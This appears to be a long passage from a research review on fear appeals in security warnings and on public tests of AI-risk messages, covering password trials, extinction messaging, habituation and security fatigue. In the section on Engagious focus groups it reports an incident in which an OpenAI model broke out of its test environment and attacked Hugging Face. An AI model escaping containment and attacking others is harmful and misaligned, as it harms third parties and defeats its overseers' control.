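Lowry, Moody and colleagues (2023), in *Examining the Differential Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Information Security Management*, pooled 383 security studies from 341 articles. They first combined the correlations the studies reported between each pair of measures, such as self-efficacy and protection motivation. They then checked which model of how the beliefs relate to one another best matched the combined figures.

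Efficacy and fear both predicted protection motivation better than threat did. Fear can differ from threat because an office worker may judge a stolen password to be both serious and likely without feeling uneasy about it. Mwagwabi and colleagues likewise found that fear was directly linked to intentions, while judgements of severity and likelihood were not. Both findings about fear fit poorly with Rogers's theory, in which calm readers with the right beliefs protect themselves just as well as frightened ones.

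Response cost, as researchers currently measure it, had no useful effect in the pooled data. But the rewards of carrying on as before strongly reduced people's motivation to protect themselves and increased their motivation to react defensively. Since response cost and these rewards are hard to separate, the measured effect of rewards may include some of the effect of cost.

Lowry and colleagues conclude that researchers should study danger control and fear control separately, as Witte did. Their conclusion supports Witte's view that defensive reactions are more than a lack of motivation.

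These results mostly show that confidence and motivation are correlated, which doesn't prove that a message that raises one will raise the other. Someone who has used a password manager for years is likely to report high levels of both. The pooled analysis isn't a fully independent check on the earlier work either, because Paul Benjamin Lowry and Gregory Moody worked on both it and the backup study.

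### Disputes about the evidence

Boss and colleagues wanted security researchers to test all of protection motivation theory, frighten some participants in experiments, measure the fear, and record behaviour as well as intentions. Their criticism became influential, and their paper ranked sixth for recent citations among the 271 research articles that *MIS Quarterly*, a leading information systems journal, published from 2015 to 2020.

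Siponen, Rönkkö and colleagues (2024), in *Protection Motivation Theory in Information Security Behavior Research*, replied that these demands misread Rogers. Boss and colleagues treated fear as a link between threat and motivation, which Rogers had explicitly rejected. Boss and colleagues also objected to security research that tested only parts of the theory, yet they cited as strong support a large meta-analysis from 2000 in which most studies had done the same. Siponen and colleagues argue that scientists often study one part of a complicated process at a time, for good reason.

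The reply is persuasive about how to test a theory, but it is less useful to an IT department that wants to know whether a particular warning will make people install an update. To find that out, someone has to show the warning to some people and not to others, then check whether their computers have been updated.

Self-reported behaviour is sometimes the best that researchers can get. Zou and colleagues explain that it is hard to fake a breach ethically, and that companies run legal risks if they let researchers experiment on their real notifications. They used real breaches and asked participants whether they had made the change. They offered a dollar for a screenshot as proof only after participants had answered, so that the money couldn't influence the answer. Some people may still have said yes to please the researchers.

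Critics also complain that experimenters rely too much on people at universities. Samtani et al. and Mwagwabi et al. both recruited elsewhere, and their results show that the choice of audience matters. Wall and Buche (2017), in *To Fear or Not to Fear?*, list other contradictions in the research on fear appeals at work. In some studies, response efficacy is among the strongest influences on intentions, while in others it has no reliable effect. More self-efficacy usually helps, but it can reduce protection when people become confident that they can stay safe without the recommended tool. They suggest that differences in participants' fear might explain some of these contradictions, but few researchers had measured it.

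### Side effects and ethics

In *Fear might motivate secure password choices in the short term* (2022), Dupuis, Renaud and Jennings tested threats and coping advice, separately and together, on people's password habits. They asked people what they planned to do and how the messages made them feel. Fear strengthened people's intentions but also produced largely negative feelings. The researchers warned that fear is short-lived, and that an experiment like theirs, which measures people only once, can make fear look effective while missing later harm. Such harm is a reasonable worry, but it has not yet been shown.

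A warning may also lead people to distrust the wrong things. Zou and colleagues describe earlier research by Huang and others on Google Chrome's leaked-password alerts, in which some users wrongly concluded that the browser could read their passwords. Similarly, someone frightened by stories of fake emails might start deleting real ones from the bank. Password experiments can't detect this mistake, because people lose little by being too suspicious of a weak password. Researchers would have to show frightened and calm people a mix of real and fake emails and count how often each group trusts a fake one or rejects a real one.

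Dupuis and Renaud (2020), in *Scoping the ethical principles of cybersecurity fear appeals*, asked whether it is right to frighten people for the sake of security. They interviewed six researchers and surveyed 11 chief information security officers, as well as members of the public. They drew their small sample of professionals partly from their own contacts and did not present the professionals' views as typical. They also weighed the practice against three theories of ethics.

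The first objection is about rights. Kant held that nobody should treat people merely as a means to an end, and a company that upsets its employees to protect its own data comes close to doing so. Frightening messages can also harm people who are already anxious. Dupuis and Renaud add that the most frightening messages seem to work best but are also the most likely to cause psychological harm, so anyone who looks only at results will be tempted to use them. But Kant also held that people should act only on rules they could want everyone to follow, and some people might be content to live in a world where others scare them for their own protection.

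Utilitarians reply that distress is acceptable if it prevents more harm than it causes. This argument is somewhat persuasive in security because one careless computer owner can endanger strangers, as happened with WannaCry. But it depends on frightening messages working better than calm ones. In the trial by Zou and colleagues, 28.0 percent of people who read the threat said they had changed their password, compared with 27.3 percent of those who read the instructions. An employer choosing between those two messages would have little reason to pick the frightening one. The balance could be different for an urgent threat to an important account, which the trial did not test.

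Dupuis and Renaud's third concern is fairness. Campaigners often aim warnings at the people most at risk, such as the elderly, and so scare people who may already be vulnerable. People outside the target group may conclude that they are safe. During the AIDS crisis, frightening campaigns added to the stigma gay men faced. Dupuis and Renaud propose six ethical principles for using frightening messages and do not call for a ban.

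Wall and Buche make a different objection about workplaces, where the sender of the warning also has power over the reader. They argue that researchers tend to adopt the employer's view of staff as a danger to be controlled, and that frightening messages discourage staff from questioning the rules. If an employer warns that anyone who fails to change their password every month is putting colleagues at risk, an employee who thinks the rule is pointless will find it hard to say so, even though Zou and colleagues, who compared official guidance, conclude that a good password policy has no arbitrary expiry dates. Employers can reasonably answer that some rules do protect everyone and that they have a duty to explain the danger. But they can explain the danger and its remedy without making staff afraid to ask questions.

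### Where fear worked

In *The Effectiveness of Abstract Versus Concrete Fear Appeals in Information Security*, Schuetz, Lowry and colleagues (2020) ran three experiments comparing abstract messages with concrete ones. An abstract message might say that attackers could compromise sensitive data, while the email about a colleague's stolen salary is concrete. Concrete messages produced stronger responses and increased both intentions to comply and actual compliance. Schuetz and colleagues suggest that some of the contradictions in earlier research arose because the messages differed in how abstract they were.

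Schuetz and colleagues also ran the same experiment with people using computers for themselves and people using them at work. The people at work reported more fear and more motivation to protect themselves. This surprised the researchers, because earlier researchers had suspected that fear appeals fail in organisations because employees don't much care about a threat to the company.

Employers can also make the threat personal by adding a punishment. Johnston and colleagues (2015) tested messages to city employees about risks such as losing a USB stick that held unencrypted data. In some messages, they added that ignoring the advice meant "letting down your peers" and might bring swift and serious sanctions. Zou and colleagues report that making the threat personal was more effective at influencing intentions to comply. Fear of discipline is an odd kind of protection motivation, though, since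 an employee can also escape punishment by hiding the mistake.

Timing probably helps too. For one month, researchers tested different password prompts on a wallpaper website with 10,000 daily users, and 427 visitors took part while creating passwords. Some visitors received no feedback, while others saw an ordinary strength meter, a short warning with a list of guidelines, or an interactive prompt that estimated how long an attacker would need to crack the password and updated as they typed. The interactive prompts helped promote more secure behavior, according to Virginia Tech's *Study: Interactive security prompts help promote more secure behavior online* (2023). A visitor who sees that a password would last three seconds can add a few characters and immediately see the estimate rise. Almost nobody who reads a warning about extinction from AI can act on it that quickly, except perhaps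 a legislator about to vote.

Adding a remedy to the threat has generally helped, but the evidence is less consistent than the theories suggest. In the trial by Zou and colleagues, only people who had read both the threat and the instructions reported clearly more password changes than those who had read neither. Zou and colleagues also describe an experiment by van Bavel and others on four kinds of online security behaviour, in which coping advice alone worked as well as advice combined with a threat, while a threat alone was less effective. Neither experiment supports sending a threat without telling people what to do.

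Fear also seems to work better on people who already take security seriously. Wall and Buche point to evidence that people with good security habits see threats as more severe, have more faith in the remedies and feel more able to use them. In the trial by Zou and colleagues, people with more careful attitudes to security were more likely to plan to change their passwords and to report having changed them, whichever text they had read. If an IT department counts only the replies to its warning, it may therefore be hearing mainly from the staff who needed it least.

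## AI risk messages tested on the public

Most people who test warnings about AI ask readers for their opinions a few minutes later, because they have no action to measure comparable to changing a password. Many of the testers also have a stake in the results. Some campaign for AI regulation, and one measured the effect of a talk about his own book.

### Do extinction warnings crowd out present harms?

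In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Critics who share this view believe dramatic stories about the future distract from current harms such as biased algorithms and fake videos. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk asked in reply why people shouldn't care about both.

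In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether warnings about AI as a threat to humanity distract people from its present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 3,000 Americans and Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about present harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in subject but not in tone.

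The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not reliably make people care less about present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read the headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, as we would expect if the headlines had distracted them. But Hoes and Gilardi had preregistered 69 hypotheses, so a few were likely to reach statistical significance by chance, and after they corrected for this, the result narrowly missed the usual threshold. In the third experiment, the difference was 0.11 points in the opposite direction, small enough to be due to chance.

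People thought present harms were more likely than a catastrophe, regardless of what they had read. They also rated the impact of the two as about equal, which is strange if they imagined a catastrophe that would kill them. Many of them may not have taken the extreme scenario literally.

Hoes and Gilardi had no obvious wish to defend extinction warnings. Hoes announced the result by saying that people put current threats ahead of "sci-fi doom". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who takes extinction risk seriously, objected to the phrase in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, but pointed out that any bias it revealed would have worked against the finding. Gilardi concluded in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that public debate shouldn't be "either-or".

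The experiments show that readers can worry about two risks at once, but not that a ministry can attend to both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) lists questions the experiments leave open, including whether talk of extinction diverts funding, expertise and regulators' attention. These resources are scarcer than readers' concern, and a survey of the public can't measure them.

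### What raises people's estimate of the danger

Johanna Roniger's master's dissertation at Oxford found that fear changes opinions about AI. The study divided 1,200 Americans into four groups. Three read versions of an article explaining that AI was advancing quickly and could cause a catastrophe, either through misuse or by escaping control. The fearful version described only the dangers, the hopeful one emphasised promising work to reduce them, and the mixed one moved from fear to hope. The fourth group read no article.

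Readers of the fearful article rated the existential risk from AI highest. Nine percent called it extremely high, compared with 2 percent of the control group, and they were a third as likely as the control group to call it extremely low. They found their article less credible, however, which somewhat weakened the effect. They were also the most supportive of a six-month pause in AI development.

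Support for regulation followed a different pattern. Roniger asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. All three articles raised support, and the hopeful one raised it most, though the differences between them could be due to chance. Feeling hopeful did not explain its lead, but its readers were more convinced that regulation would work and found the article more credible. This fits Bigsby and Albarracín's finding that a frightening message gains most from an explanation of why the remedy works.

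Roniger wrote the articles herself and acknowledges that they differ in more than emotion, so the hopeful one may have done well for reasons other than its tone. She also says she tested too many things without firm hypotheses. Her funding came from Lightspeed Grants, a programme close to the people who worry most about existential risk, but that doesn't explain the hopeful article's success.

Reading about the dangers of AI may also weaken people's faith in a remedy. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) found little sign that describing AI in human terms changes readers' opinions of it. To check that a single reading session could change opinions at all, they gave another 100 Americans a "Doomsday" condition, which consisted of excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks and major harms from AI. They analysed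 responses from the 97 who passed a reading test.

Those readers had a more negative view of AI's effect on society afterward and less confidence that testing can make AI safe. The first result is firmer because Hou and colleagues asked the same question before and after. Their questions about safety testing differed each time, and that analysis had no comparison group, so some of the drop may come from the wording. They could not tell whether the articles had made people more worried about losing control of AI. The researchers worked at New York University and Boston University on public grants, and they included the warning as a side test, not because they were campaigning for it.

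Arguments seem to change people's views less than alarming articles do. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the risks of advanced AI, describes four small polls of about 570 Americans in total. Participants estimated the probability that advanced AI would cause human extinction or leave humanity substantially disempowered, read one of eleven short arguments, and then estimated it again. In the main poll of 500 people, 20 percent raised their estimate, 15 percent lowered it and 65 percent did not change it. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points.

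One of the eleven was a dummy argument that AI might contribute a lot to music production. Participants found it the third most compelling, but it was among the worst at raising their estimates. Either many people were not reading closely or "compelling" meant something different to them than it did to the researchers. AI Impacts calls its poll "small and scrappy".

In the first of the four polls, which presented each argument with counterarguments, 21 of the 40 participants lowered their estimate and only 7 raised it. A warning that works on its own in a pamphlet may therefore do badly in a debate.

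A survey at a live Harvard event suggests the opposite. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed people who came to hear Nate Soares talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in March 2026. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for 13 minutes. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered the survey both before and after the event.

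The median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment, if AI companies carried on largely unimpeded, rose from the 40–60 percent band to the 60–80 percent band. The average rose only from 50.5 to 56.9 percent, and 54 of the 89 people did not change their answer. Those who already knew the subject changed their estimates least.

| Prior familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
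|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The two experts who lowered their estimates are too few to show much. The newcomers' responses are more informative, but these people had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title. Before the talk, 93 percent of the 89 newcomers already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70 percent of American voters in a 2023 poll on the same statement. Kestin and Soares had no comparison group, and people who have just heard a speaker's case may feel some pressure to agree with him, even anonymously. Soares was also the speaker, an author of the book and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, so he had good reason to hope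 for an increase. He and Kestin acknowledge most of these limits.

UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes an experiment that the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang ran on 2,440 American adults in March 2024. Some participants read that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers in many professions by 2026, others by 2030 or 2060, and a control group read no forecast. Only the most distant forecast, 2060, clearly raised worry about losing work, perhaps because people believed it more. None of the forecasts made much difference to support for retraining, a basic income or other policies. AI has advanced a great deal since 2024, and a forecast of imminent change might now sound more plausible.

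### Executives' warnings and a real incident

People who warn about AI often cite the fears of the scientists who built it and the executives who sell it. In the AI Impacts polls, the argument from expert opinion was the least effective at raising estimates of extinction risk. One reader suggested that many participants would have learned from it that experts were less worried than they were. Participants read that experts gave extinction a substantial probability, "e.g. 5%", but their own initial estimates had averaged 24 percent, with a median of 11.

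Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) found a similar weakness in executives' warnings. Engagious, an American message-testing firm, ran two rounds of focus groups in July and August 2026, with separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Participants turned a dial up or down as they listened, so the researchers could see how they reacted to each sentence.

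In the first round, the script argued that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run companies that make AI, had warned of them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Between the rounds, more details emerged about the OpenAI model that had broken out of its test environment and attacked Hugging Face. The second script told that story instead of citing the executives. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that risks that had looked like fearmongering in the first round now seemed plausible.

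The comparison is suggestive, but it isn't an experiment, because the two rounds took place weeks apart without random assignment. Engagious also changed other things between rounds, such as admitting in the script that the danger sounds like Hollywood. Its report doesn't give the number of participants or name a client, and it presents the results as a guide to winning support for safety rules. Even so, the finding agrees with the security experiments in which concrete messages beat abstract ones. Listeners can also verify the Hugging Face incident by looking it up, which they can't do with an executive's opinion.

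### Which harms people say would move them

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues directly compared messages about extinction with messages about other dangers of AI. They work for the Seismic Foundation, which tries to raise public concern about AI, the campaign agency Blue State, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. In October 2025 they surveyed 1,063 Americans about 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

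Each person answered 15 questions. In each question, they saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling. They saw each message about three times, alongside different ones. This method, called maximum difference scaling, stops people from rating everything highly.

Messages about jobs ranked first and messages about children second. Existential risk ranked last overall, and last or second-last in most groups, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth. The mental health theme also scored poorly, mainly because of one message about an AI therapist that made its user doubt reality. People chose the other two mental health messages as best about as often as worst.

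A ranking like this doesn't measure how much any message moves people. Respondents must pick a worst message each time they pick a best, so some theme has to finish last even if all six would get people to call. The ranking also depends on people knowing what would move them. LSE's *How climate movements can use social media* describes a case in which people told researchers that gentle and polite climate messages would motivate them, but urgent ones did better in a test on 350,000 people.

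Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, ran a British trial with 3,467 adults in March 2026, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post by a technology founder on the forum LessWrong. The Lab randomly assigned people to read about different harms from AI, then used an index running to 100 to measure their willingness to act. Messages about environmental harm scored 100, lost jobs 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action. By the end, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

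The founder argues for leading with proximate harms, and the Lab also has an interest, since one of its staff wrote in Waging Nonviolence (2025) that its research could help a future AI safety movement. But both want action on AI, and neither gains from playing down extinction for its own sake. Nor do Trippenbach and colleagues, who also want action, regard extinction as a real danger and wrote that others who share that view would find their conclusion counterintuitive. They do have a reason to believe in their strategy, though, and had largely made the case for it before they ran the test.

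### What people do after reading

Signing a petition takes little effort, but fewer people do it than surveys suggest. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Some read a statement about AI and automation from an invented politician. The pessimistic version predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions and promised to protect workers, the optimistic version promised growth, and the balanced version combined the two. A control group read nothing.

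The pessimistic statement raised the share of people who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points, from a base of 64 percent. Across the whole sample, about 43 percent said they would sign one of three petitions. When they could click through to Change.org at the end of the survey, around 3 percent signed, or roughly one in fourteen of those who had said they would. In Zou and colleagues' trial of breached passwords, more than two in five of those who intended to change a password later said they had done so, even though changing a password takes more effort than signing a petition.

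Battiston and colleagues wanted to know why political parties ignore AI. They found that the optimistic and balanced statements lowered people's willingness to sign a petition by about 3 points, and concluded that making AI a political issue changes which policies people prefer but reduces mobilisation. The pessimistic petition drew 36 percent of the signatures, and the balanced petition drew 52 percent.

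Opinion tests may also identify the wrong message as the most effective. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had chatbots try to change people's attitudes on some questions and their behaviour on others, such as signing real petitions or giving money to charity. They collected 17,950 responses and found no evidence of a correlation between the effects on attitudes and the effects on behaviour. The chatbots did not argue about extinction, but the result is still relevant to Roniger's fearful article and the AI Impacts arguments, because a text that raises people's estimate of the danger may be no better than another at getting them to act on it.

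It is also unclear how long any of the changes last, since nearly all these researchers questioned people right after the reading. King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* offers a more hopeful result, that workers who read expert commentary on the benefits or risks of AI in government still held changed opinions days later. That subject, though, is much closer to everyday politics than extinction is.

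### The efficacy problem

Suppose a woman reads that AI could kill everyone within ten years, and that she should ask her representative to support a treaty halting the most dangerous work. Her threat appraisal may already be high, since the people AI Impacts polled thought the danger fairly likely before they read anything. She weighs this threat against the rewards of carrying on as before, such as the help she gets from a chatbot at work or the cures she hopes AI will find for her father.

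Her coping appraisal falls short on response efficacy, which here involves two separate beliefs, that the treaty would work and that her call would help bring it about. In a message about passwords, these are a single belief. If she thinks a treaty would remove most of the danger, but that the chance of getting one is 5 percent whether or not she calls, she can strongly support it in a survey and never make the call.

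This would explain much of the pattern in the tests. Roniger found that the first belief predicted support for regulation. Two-thirds of the people Battiston and colleagues asked wanted politicians to act, which also requires only the first belief, while signing and calling require the second. Most of the texts did little to strengthen either belief. One of the doomsday articles that Hou and colleagues used called for "immediate, proactive measures". Like the online shop's advice to take appropriate steps, this doesn't tell readers what to do.

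Some of Engagious's participants raised the problem themselves. Conservative men worried that nothing would bind China if the United States restrained itself, though most of them supported a binding international agreement. Some liberals expected companies to flout the rules or the government to enforce them badly, and one woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?" Conservatives still responded better to specific measures than to "more regulation." The script offered several, including government tests of AI systems, mandatory incident reports and a switch to turn a system off in a crisis.

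Warning people about near-term harms does not necessarily lead them to act. In the focus groups that Trippenbach and colleagues describe, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics, because they thought it was up to them to retrain. That may be why job loss came first when Americans chose between messages but scored only 58 on the British index of willingness to act. Residents fighting a data centre are in a much better position to act because they know which council will vote on it and when. The founder's LessWrong post mentions a small Pennsylvania town where a petition with about 1,800 signatures stopped a project.

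Environmental harm may therefore have topped the British index partly because people could see something to do about it. Harms near to people also tend to be the ones they can act against, and none of these tests measured the two effects separately. So the results don't prove that nearness is what matters, though campaigners usually treat them as proof.

### Lead with proximate harms or with extinction?

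Trippenbach and colleagues recommend leading with jobs and children. They give three psychological reasons why extinction warnings fail: people push away reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage poorly with dangers unlike anything they have experienced. They acknowledge inferring these reasons from research on other subjects. The first reason is the weakest, because Tannenbaum and colleagues found no reliable difference in effect between frightening messages that mentioned death and those that did not.

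The third is more plausible, though making a danger feel near may not be enough. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had people write a story, with help from an AI, about a distant danger striking their own lives. Compared with reading an expert's story, this made cuts to science funding feel closer by 0.36 standard deviations (1,007 people) and attacks on satellites by 0.38 (894 people). Attitudes to policy, however, moved by 0.54 for satellites but only 0.16 for science funding. Making an AI takeover feel close may or may not change what people want done about it.

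The larger argument for emphasizing proximate harms is that public anger over them could lead to policies that would also help against a catastrophe. Anger over a child harmed by a chatbot, for example, could lead to safety tests before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers. Trippenbach and colleagues compare this with the way separate worries about air, wildlife and energy grew into environmental policy. They concede that the response could instead stop at age limits for chatbots, which would calm the public and leave the most powerful systems untouched.

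Soares and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute prefer to state their most extreme concerns plainly. Soares has urged people who share his fears to do the same, because listeners notice when a speaker seems embarrassed by his own view. He and Eliezer Yudkowsky also want an international halt, and worrying about a chatbot's effect on a teenager gives people no reason to ask for one. A campaigner who talks about jobs while privately fearing extinction also risks losing trust, since opponents will sooner or later quote the private view.

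There is some evidence for speaking plainly about extinction, though it is weaker than the evidence for messages about jobs and children. At Harvard, none of the 15 people with little prior knowledge lowered their estimate, and most raised it. The LessWrong post that argues against using the danger of extinction to persuade the public also reports that the campaign group ControlAI, with a team of three, used it to persuade more than a hundred British parliamentarians to back AI safety measures publicly. Legislators are an unusual audience, though, because they can vote on the remedy. An hour with a well-prepared speaker also differs greatly from one sentence in a list of 18.

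Nuclear weapons complicate the claim that people can't face extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, affected public opinion, but they answer that Hiroshima had happened and millions of viewers remembered bombed cities. That is a fair answer, but it suggests that a frightening future becomes easier to believe once something like it has occurred. The Hugging Face incident seems to have had this effect on Engagious's participants.

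As a compromise, Engagious recommends a script that starts with jobs, children and data centres, moves on to the Hugging Face incident, and only then describes catastrophe and the rules that might prevent it. This is probably the best-supported order for a general audience at the moment, although focus groups are weak evidence. Participants in the first round backed all six policies offered, whether or not they feared a catastrophe, so a campaign that wants only those policies could leave out extinction, while a campaign for a worldwide halt would have to mention it.

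A better test would give one group an hour of messages about extinction from AI and another an hour of messages about AI's effect on jobs, end both with the same request and phone number, and count the calls from each group.

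## Why repeated security warnings stop working

Most of the experiments described so far showed people a frightening message once. An office worker gets such messages every month, and warnings from her computer interrupt her in between. When she deletes the IT department's tenth email about stolen salaries, she could have any of four reasons, though her employer may blame complacency. The emails may look so alike that she no longer takes them in, or the other security tasks in her job may have worn her out. She may have read the advice and decided that it isn't worth the trouble. Or she may have stopped believing the sender because nobody has stolen her salary.

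An employer who misjudges why warnings have stopped working can make things worse. A flashing red banner may get the attention of a worker who has stopped noticing the warning emails, but it will only irritate one who has read them all and thinks the advice is pointless.

### Habituation

Habituation is the weakening of a response to a signal as the signal is repeated. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) describe it in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* as an unconscious process. When a person first sees a warning, the brain forms a mental model of it. The brain then compares later warnings with this model and gives less attention to those that match. A warning that doesn't match gets more attention again. Attention also partly recovers after a break from the warnings, because the model fades.

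For years researchers mostly inferred habituation from people ignoring warnings. Seven of the 11 earlier studies that Vance and colleagues list did this, although people also ignore warnings because they are tired or sceptical. Cristian Bravo-Lillo and colleagues used a better test, showing people the same message many times in quick succession and then changing its contents. Only 14 percent noticed the change immediately.

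In their first experiment on how habituation develops over several days, Vance and colleagues had 15 people lie in a brain scanner for about half an hour on each of five consecutive days while an eye tracker followed their gaze. Every day, participants saw 20 warnings four times each in the same form, and 20 others in four versions: with a symbol, a red background, a wobble or a zoom. They also saw pictures of ordinary software, including 20 new ones each day. The researchers used responses to the new pictures to separate tiredness from the effect of repetition.

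Activity in the brain's visual areas fell each time a warning was repeated. People's eyes paused an average of 9.1 times per viewing on the first day and 7.35 times on the fifth. Some attention returned overnight, but it still declined over the week. Within a day, the number of pauses fell about a third more slowly for warnings that kept changing. *From Warning to Wallpaper* describes similar results from two earlier experiments, one with 25 people in a scanner and one that tracked the mouse movements of 80 people on their own computers.

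People who look less closely at a warning may still obey it, so Vance and colleagues also ran a three-week experiment with 102 students on the students' own Android phones. Each weekday, the students chose, installed and ranked three apps from an online store that the researchers secretly ran. Before each download, the store listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers had told the students to refuse any app that requested permission to charge their credit card, delete their photos, record through the microphone at any time or sell their browsing data, and every student had passed a quiz on these rules. One group always saw the same warning design, while the other saw a design that varied each time.

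At the start, both groups refused 87 percent of the risky apps. After three weeks, the group with the fixed design refused 55 percent and the group with the changing design 76 percent. In the fixed-design group, each extra warning lowered the odds of a refusal by less than 3 percent. But the students saw about 71 warnings each on average, and by the end the odds in that group were less than a fifth of what they had been.

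The students still knew which requests were dangerous. At the end of the experiment, they rated their concern about the four forbidden requests at 6.0 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.0 for the harmless ones. A more frightening explanation of the dangers would have added little to what they already believed.

The app experiment can't fully separate habituation from other reasons for ignoring a warning. The researchers had checked that all the apps were safe, so students who installed a forbidden one came to no harm, and some may have begun to trust the store. Others may have grown bored with the daily task. But neither trust nor boredom explains why the changing design did better, since the apps were as safe and the task as dull for both groups.

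Habituation can also spread from one kind of message to another. Android users see nearly 26 notifications a day on average, according to an analysis of about 40,000 people that Vance and colleagues cite. *The Fog of Warnings* describes three experiments on how tuning out such notifications leads people to tune out security warnings too, which may happen even when they can tell the two apart. Making the warnings look different from notifications, or requiring a different response to them, reduced the problem.

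The remedy for habituation is to show warnings less often, vary their appearance and keep them distinct from everyday messages. Novelty also wears off, though. Refusals fell by 11 points even among students whose warnings kept changing. An IT department could apply these findings by sending an email only when it has a new case to describe, instead of repeating the same email with the same red triangle. That seems sensible, but the experiments tested pop-up warnings, not emails.

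### Security fatigue

Security fatigue is weariness of, or reluctance to deal with, computer security. It differs from habituation, in which people barely notice a warning, because fatigued people see the warning but are too tired to make another decision. NIST's *'Security Fatigue' Can Cause Computer Users to Feel Hopeless and Act Recklessly* (2016) summarises interviews that researchers at the US standards agency held with 40 computer users. It reports that people who have to make more security decisions than they can manage tend to put them off, choose the easiest option, act on impulse or break the rules.

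The researchers asked participants what they did online and what they knew about security icons, tools and terms. More than half alluded to being weary, although the researchers had not asked about fatigue. One complained of "being bombarded by 'watch out for this or watch out for that.'" Others were tired of remembering usernames and PINs, or of getting locked out of their accounts after a typing mistake.

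The study was published in 2016, but its interviews took place between January and March 2011, in the Washington area and central Pennsylvania, according to eWeek's *How 'Security Fatigue' Affects Our Choices Online* (2016). They therefore don't cover how people felt after the large breaches at Target and Equifax. CyberScoop's *NIST study warns on cyber 'security fatigue'* pointed out that the participants don't statistically represent the American population. There were only 40 of them, so "more than half" could mean as few as 21 people. The interviews are good evidence of what security fatigue feels like, but they can't show how common it is or whether it caused anyone to choose a bad password.

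Some of what the researchers heard doesn't sound like fatigue. Many participants thought they were too unimportant for anyone to want their data, and didn't know anybody who had been hacked. In protection motivation theory, this is a low threat appraisal, and relieving fatigue wouldn't change it. Others asked how they could protect their data when large organisations could not, a doubt that can turn into resignation. Both attitudes can accompany fatigue, but people can also hold them without being tired.

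#### The compliance budget

For *The compliance budget*, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) interviewed 17 employees of two large companies. They concluded that people follow security rules until the accumulated demands reach a certain point, after which compliance wanes. They compare willingness to comply to a budget, which managers can spend well or badly.

Suppose an employee will tolerate 20 minutes of security work a week. She spends 10 minutes encrypting customer files and 5 logging in. Her employer then requires her to fill in a form about every suspicious email, which takes another 10 minutes a week. The total of 25 minutes is over her limit, so she may well stop encrypting the files, which is slow and which nobody checks. The new rule would then make the company less safe, even if the form is useful. An employer who considers each rule separately won't foresee this.

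According to the slides *Designing for the Human Element in Security*, the burden of a task for employees includes mental effort, delays, and having to start again after a failure, as well as the time it takes. The burden people perceive matters more than the time one could measure. Some people respond by avoiding the situation altogether, for example by not answering email from home or by refusing a company laptop. They break no rule, so their employer might count them as compliant.

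Later interviews support the idea that security rules compete with work. *Comply or die is dead* describes the reasons 126 employees gave for not following their organisations' security policies, including a perceived conflict between security and productive work. As with the compliance budget, this evidence is self-reported, and employees may have found it easier to blame a rule that gets in the way of work than to admit laziness.

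Feeling overwhelmed doesn't always make people lose interest. In *Confident yet Concerned*, Adama, Biddle and colleagues (2026) surveyed 236 computing students in Auckland and divided them by their attitudes into two groups of almost equal size. The group that felt less prepared and less confident was also the one that wanted to learn more. Students who answer a survey for course credit are a poor guide to tired employees, but the result is a reason not to infer fatigue from low confidence alone.

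The remedy for fatigue is to ask less of people. NIST's researchers recommended limiting the number of security decisions people have to make, making the right choice simple and designing for consistent decisions. Employers can also remove some decisions entirely through default settings. The advice on consistency seems to conflict with the finding that changing a warning's look keeps people's attention. A designer could do both by varying the colours and symbols while leaving the safe button in the same place. However, more eye-catching warnings will still not help a worker who already gets too many.

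### Reasoned refusal

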